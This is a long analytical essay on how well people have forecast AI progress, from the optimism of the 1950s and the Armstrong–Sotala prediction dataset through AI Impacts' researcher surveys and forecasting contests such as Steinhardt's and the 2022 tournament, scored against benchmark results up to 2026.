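Muehlhauser found one period of widespread optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists on narrow tasks. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner about $40 million a year by 1986. This investment boom also led to disappointment, but he concludes that the boom was mostly about commercial products. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near its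 height, to warn one another against raising expectations too high. The collection of predictions Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

Some people doubted the optimists even before 1973. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait for a machine that intelligent and whether he would live to see it.

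The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll that asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, describes the 67 respondents as British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992, and the second by 2022, when no system matched an adult across the whole range of mental work. Only the most common answer, more than 50 years, could still be right.

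MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, judged that these respondents "did pretty well". That may be too generous, because an answer of "more than 50 years" is hard to get wrong and the poll did not measure how confident anyone was. Still, a forecaster who followed the majority in the 1972 poll would not have expected human-level AI by the early 1990s.

Muehlhauser does not think anyone should draw strong conclusions from the pattern of old predictions. He guesses that if he had done under 15 hours of reading and talked mostly with optimists like Simon, he might well have believed their predictions. With more than 40 hours of reading, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight, but his guess suggests that people who looked for evidence for doubt could have found it at the time.

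### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if someone gave one. If someone predicted only less or more advanced AI, he used the date for that.

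Predictions of human-level AI disagreed widely, often by 50 years. The most common forecast was that it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 others in that range. They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed clustered in much the same way. They concluded that AI experts had no special skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

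They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths. The evidence is against it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the predictor would probably die, only 12 gave a date within five years of that point. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which re-examined the collection, found almost no relation between a predictor's age and the predicted waiting time (a correlation of −0.017).

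The finding about experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. The 62 "expert" entries matched a column recording how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction rested on expert opinion without further reasons. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala confirmed the error in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong redid the comparison, sorting the predictors by occupation.

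| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although the data are thin. The cluster around 20 years appears in every group except the "others". Self-interest could explain it, since a date 20 years away is close enough to attract attention and far enough to avoid embarrassment, but honest forecasters can produce the same pattern. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will have a median forecast about 23 years ahead, and if AI has not arrived ten years later, the median will still be about 23 years ahead.

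AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters have not changed. So if the failed predictions in the real collection look like the whole set, later forecasters must have been giving different answers from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

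AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had a similar spread of waiting times until human-level AI. If the older forecasters were using poor methods, this similarity is some reason to distrust the newer ones too.

### Who makes public predictions

The collection is also a poor guide to what researchers believed, because it consists mostly of predictions that people chose to make in public. The median prediction in the whole collection put AI 30 years away, but all six statements from before 1980 put it closer than that. If early predictors had been like the rest, the chance of this would be about 1.6%, the same as tossing six heads in a row. The 1972 poll had about ten times as many respondents as there were early statements, and their median was 50 years.

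AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions with early dates are published more often. People tend to announce views that others will find surprising, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to worry about it in public. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it by then, but may not if she expects it in 2080. Record-keeping can add to this bias. When Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

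These effects seem modest. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and estimates that the effects make the median public prediction less than a decade too early. Career choice may matter more, because people who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts attributes most of this gap to bias, but acknowledges that the AGI researchers may have known something the others did not. The median dates, 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others, are still in the future.

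The collection is small as well as skewed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, including survey responses. AI Impacts cut the collection's 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable items. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those 65 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

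### Why success at chess misled people

Some of the early optimism came from judging how close general intelligence was by progress on one difficult task. Many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the name "first-step fallacy" for the broader mistake of thinking that anyone who gets a simple program to work has already begun to build a practical, intelligent machine.

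In people, skill at chess is a fairly reliable sign of other abilities. Anyone who plays it well can also hold a conversation, recognise a face and find the way home, so chess looks like the hard part. A computer that plays chess need not have any of those other abilities. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, a method that does not help a machine understand a story. When it beat the world champion in 1997, Simon and Newell's chess forecast finally came true, but machines still could not handle the range of problems that Simon had expected them to solve.

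A researcher can make the same mistake by extending a program within one field. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the researchers had found that the methods behind their successful demonstrations did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems, so the demonstrations had not shown how much work remained.

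## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Most public predictions of human-level AI come from people who chose to announce them, so they are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone in a defined group the same questions. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with nearly the same questions, so the results also show how their expectations have changed.

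### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and kept almost all the questions identical, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 Grace and colleagues expanded the survey to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 email addresses and paid respondents $50 for around 16 minutes of questions. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

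The response rate has fallen each time, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. This distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. Most characteristics like these made little difference to people's forecasts, but participants who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others.

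The invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of participants had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI might arrive, but it also means that many of the forecasts were probably first guesses. AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably also included too few staff from the leading AI companies, who see new systems before anyone else does, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

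### From thousands of answers to one date

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each participant's three answers. They average the resulting curves year by year, and the survey's median date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose one participant gives human-level AI a 10% chance within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within 20. Another gives it 10% within 20 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 150. Their probabilities for 20 years are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%, so the combined median is 20 years. The participants' own medians are ten and 60 years, and the midpoint between them is 35.

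This probably explains why people quote two dates for the 2016 survey. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2061, while 2056 matches the median answer of 40 years among participants asked for a year. The 2022 survey also has two dates, because AI Impacts first reported 2059 and changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data and correcting its code.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. For example, some participants wrote "never". A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years instead. They report that the choice of number made no difference to the results.

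The table shows the combined medians for the two versions of the question, about all tasks and about all occupations.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for human-level AI (AI that can do all tasks) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period in which companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same period, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This suggests that few participants had worked out their date for human-level AI from their dates for individual tasks.

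The year by which participants gave human-level AI a 10% chance moved much less. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The year 2025 has passed without human-level AI, as should happen with nine out of ten such forecasts if they are well calibrated.

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be as good as a typical human at most professions. The median date by which they gave this an even chance was between 2040 and 2050. By the end of 2024, researchers gave about the same date for a harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

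### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can score the median dates in the table yet, but participants in 2016 also forecast 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

The survey asked researchers how many years it would take before each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year. Levermore therefore used their forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a public demonstration. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that ten had been achieved. The ten included transcribing speech as well as a typical person and writing simple Python programs. He concluded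 that the researchers had done "a fairly good job".

A total can be right even if the individual forecasts are poor, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. Two copies of his post with the same date give different scores, 0.19 and 0.21, and neither explains the difference. The copy with the 0.21 score includes his full table of forecasts and verdicts, and recalculating the score from that table also gives 0.21.

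That score beats the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, but 0.25 was easy to beat because most of the milestones had not happened. The researchers expected nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, to happen. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers got the overall pace about right, but their views on which milestones would come first improved their score very little.

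When Levermore made every forecast 1.5 times slower or faster, the score worsened to between 0.26 and 0.29, which supports the researchers' estimate of the pace. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, it worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 with his method, so the evidence is weaker than it seemed.

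Levermore acknowledges that his verdicts were partly subjective, and changing a few of them would change the score considerably. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one that participants had given, so he treated 24 of the milestones as having a 10% chance. Changing his verdict on any one of those 24 moves the score by 0.025. He judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and pass a plagiarism check, or translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person. Someone who disagreed on both would give the researchers 0.26, which is worse than they would have scored by always saying 50%. He also judged that AI could explain its moves in computer games and answer questions that have no settled answer. Someone who disagreed only on those two would give the researchers 0.16. His own 90% range for the number of milestones achieved was seven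 to 15.

The record also contains few confident forecasts. Researchers had given only eight of the milestones at least an even chance of happening in the period, and four of those eight happened. For 15 of the 32 milestones, researchers' median estimate put an even chance exactly ten years away. Those 15 include assembling any Lego set and producing a song that listeners could mistake for Taylor Swift's, and careful estimates for such different tasks are unlikely to all be the same. The ten years ended in 2026, so a new scoring would have much more evidence than Levermore had.

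### Two questions, two answers

Changing the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. The largest example is the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations, which has ranged from 56 years in the 2024 survey to 104 years in the 2022 survey.

The two answers cannot both be right. Machines that could do every task could do every job, including a surgeon's, because planning the work and dealing with patients are also tasks. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks.

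Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Slow adoption would not explain the gap, because both questions are about feasibility. The blogger thezvi raises that possibility in *AI Impacts Survey*, asking whether researchers really expect society to have AI that is better than people at everything and then hardly use it for generations.

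Forecasts for the same milestone also differ depending on how the question is asked. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its participants to name the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. In 2023 the median forecast for human-level AI was 2040 in the first group and 2057 in the second. Because participants were assigned at random, the gap very probably comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they give the two equal weight, and the published date of 2047 lies between them.

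The contradiction is clearest in the 2016 survey, where participants asked for a year gave human-level AI an even chance within 40 years, but participants asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance within the same period. The wording of a question does not change the chance of an event, so at least one of these answers must be wrong. The probability question may have made long waits seem normal by mentioning 10, 20 and 40 years, but the surveys did not test this. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten of the narrower milestones and found that the probability question produced later forecasts for only five, with no difference for three and earlier forecasts for two.

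Wording can matter even more when people estimate very small chances. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Participants gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

Framing effects distort comparisons less when surveys use the same wording. In 2023, even the group whose wording produced later forecasts put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Researchers therefore expected human-level AI sooner than they had in 2022, whichever wording is better.

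### The mathematics forecast

The largest known miss concerns the task of solving one of a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023 the combined forecast gave this task an even chance within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks and ten years longer than for installing the wiring in a new house. Todd reports that the median in December 2024 was about 2054, a few years later than the 2023 forecast implied.

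In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. If the proof is correct, AI did this about 28 years before the median date the surveyed researchers gave, and less than two years after they gave it. Todd wrote on 24 October that nobody had yet formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years.

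On 6 October, OpenAI published more results in a collection of manuscripts alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The collection contains 722 manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The survey task also requires the system to work without further human help, so a correct proof alone would not show that AI has done the task.

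A median of 2054 left roughly a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, if the chance had been the same every year. The mathematics forecast also attracts attention because it is the worst of several dozen. But if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers were wrong about the order of progress as well as the date, unless AI has also managed nearly all of the other 38 tasks. Moving every forecast earlier by the same factor would not correct the order. Levermore found a milder version of this problem in 2023, when text generation and coding were ahead of the 2016 forecasts, and game playing and robotics were behind them.

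The December 2024 answers also conflict with each other. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2042, but an even chance of solving one famous mathematics problem only by 2054. Mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so a machine that was better than people at every task should not need another 12 years.

Few other forecasters did better. Todd gave the milestone a 7% chance of being reached by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

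### Surveys as a record of belief

Grace and colleagues defend the surveys without claiming that their participants are good forecasters. They argue that AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, so their guesses are worth combining with trends in hardware, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists. They also note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when individual errors cancel out, but not when a question's wording pushes everyone the same way or when nearly everyone underestimates progress in the same field.

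A more modest defence of surveys is that they record what a field believes, which is worth knowing even when the predicted dates are inaccurate. Governments deciding whether to prepare for severe risks may want to know how many specialists take those risks seriously. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio. Participants split almost evenly on whether faster, slower or current-speed AI progress would make them most optimistic.

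The framing effects weaken this defence too. A researcher with a settled view of when human-level AI will arrive should give roughly the same date however the question is worded, so answers that move by decades suggest that many participants don't have one. Questions about risk have a similar problem. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Someone can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else, so this is consistent with the median of 10%, but either number alone would give a misleading picture of the field. The surveys are more reliable when they repeat an identical question, because a change in the answers then probably reflects a change in opinion.

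Even as a record of belief, the latest survey was out of date when AI Impacts published it, in the same month that OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. Its answers were more than 18 months old, and opinion may have moved a long way since they were collected. In the October 2026 poll that Playtech describes, 66% of researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, although 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. That poll had only 103 participants and used a much looser definition of AGI, so we can't tell from it how far AI Impacts' median of 2042 would have moved.

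## Do superforecasters or company leaders forecast AI better than researchers?

AI Impacts' surveys record what AI researchers expect, but judging whether other groups forecast better requires asking them the same questions. Since 2021, organisers have run several contests and panels that allow this comparison between researchers and superforecasters. Company leaders rarely take part, and the forecasts they make in interviews and essays are harder to score.

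### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on the prediction site Hypermind. Participants forecast the best AI score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became the standard test cases for forecasters. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

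The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, while Steinhardt had expected slower progress. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU it was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had been 90% sure of. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on one and slightly slower on the other.

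The 12.7% forecast for MATH was far too low because researchers published a score of 50.3%, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high. Benchmark scores often jump when someone releases a better system, so a forecast for one particular day is a noisy test of a forecaster's judgement.

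Weak incentives may also have contributed. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 participants, or about $80 each, and Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used software without that limit. But they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

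*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts after the second set of results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the AI experts from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters from the same tournament, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. Both results landed near the middle of the ranges he had forecast in July 2022. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU that month was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

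The evidence for the ranking is thin, because Steinhardt was judging himself on only two results. The tournament participants had forecast scores for 2024, which were not yet known, so he compared their forecasts with what Metaculus expected in August 2023. The Metaculus forecasts implied a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the level that the superforecasters had been 95% sure it would stay below, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the equivalent level for the AI experts.

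The rules were also open to dispute. Shortly after the June 2023 deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. One of the benchmark's makers argued in the comments on Steinhardt's post that such results should not count, because the human test-takers had no calculators. Another reader found nothing in Metaculus's question that excluded such results.

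In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI experts were worse than forecasters at predicting progress. He later changed his mind, partly because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament experts wrote down probabilities and had some money at stake. Offhand answers may also explain some of the weak results in AI Impacts' surveys, where most participants had not thought much about the subject.

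### The 2022 tournament

The tournament Steinhardt used was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

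Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
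| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each result as an event that either happened or didn't, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four questions is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, both far worse than always saying 50%. The comparison is harsh because the Institute picked out these four results as surprises, and they nearly amount to a single surprise, since the same advances in language models lay behind all of them.

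Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the whole tournament. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

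In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, but they may also have shared a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own subject, which happened to be right this time. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is correct.

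Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

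The Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but it found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. Some of the next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The survey on 2025

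Most of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey. As a group, they were neither superforecasters nor a sample of researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. They were probably among the most optimistic people about the pace of AI, so their errors help test the idea that everyone underestimates it.

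Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering where a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Epoch AI reviewed the written reasons of a few dozen participants. Some had relied on a general impression that Cybench was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

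On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the forecasters predicted a score of 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems explained it. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models may therefore have had less room to improve beyond 81% than the forecasters assumed.

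The FrontierMath result also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some people answered the survey after OpenAI reported a score of 24% for its o3 model. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had passed it before the year began. Later answers were much higher. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch AI to make the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

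The survey's forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities, and participants forecast whether each grade would rise. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

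Participants made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many participants wrote that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

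Doing well one year did not guarantee accurate forecasts the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made new forecasts in mid-January 2026. By early March, her forecast for the time horizon at 50% success already looked too cautious, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. Over the summer, she decided she had also been wrong to forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although on closer inspection this was less clear than she had thought.

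### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a fixed panel that includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each one, nearly three times as long as participants in AI Impacts' survey.

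The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected at least 90% by then. By September 2026 the score was 94%, according to Todd. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the later scores may come from a slightly different test. Still, unless the corrections raised the score by nearly 20 points, AI passed the median expert's forecast more than three years early.

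Superforecasters on the panel mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts. Individuals differed much more than these groups did. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but a quarter of experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The median forecast was much closer to what seems to have happened than the AI Impacts forecast was, though AI Impacts had asked about AI solving a problem alone, which is harder.

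The table collects the main forecasts from the contest, the survey and the panel. The revenue figures are annualised.

| Target | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Changes that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3%, June 2022 | Record set on the closing day |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 21% | 69.6%, June 2023 | Dispute over whether AI could run code |
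| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5%, June 2022 | None known |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Survey on 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Result covers five of seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey on 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | OpenAI later found faulty tests |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey on 2025 | 62% | 82% | None known |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey on 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI first gave 66.3% |
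| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey on 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Many forecasts came after o3 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Panel experts, 2025 | 75% | 94%, September 2026 | Problems corrected in June 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd, on the panel | 23% | 53%, end of 2025 | None known |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | Seven months still to run |
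| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion, July 2026 | Excludes xAI, unlike the survey on 2025 |

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' AI forecasts over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. He found company leaders mostly a little too optimistic, and wrote that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

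He has a stake in the conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That accusation looks weaker if the conclusion is right. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own errors, saying that about three of the informal projections in his article were on track and three or four were too slow. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average for every group on the panel, yet AI had scored more than double his forecast a year before the deadline. He did better on the time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026 when most panellists expected three.

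Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also creates a problem, because underestimates show up first. If a forecast says AI will reach 75% on a benchmark by 2030, a higher score in 2026 shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The same applies to forecasts of the time horizon and revenue in 2026. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may yet be too high, as he acknowledges.

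The survey on 2025 avoids this bias because all its questions have closed. Of its five benchmark forecasts, two were clear underestimates, two were nearly exact and one was an overestimate. This record is much less lopsided than Todd's, but the survey's participants were unusually optimistic. The evidence supports Todd's claim that most people underestimated the pace of progress, but suggests that the error was smaller among people who already expected fast progress.

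Todd ranks experts above superforecasters, which matches the results of the 2022 tournament, and Steinhardt had already ranked them the same way. But the gap may have closed, because in spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than its experts did.

### Were company leaders only slightly early?

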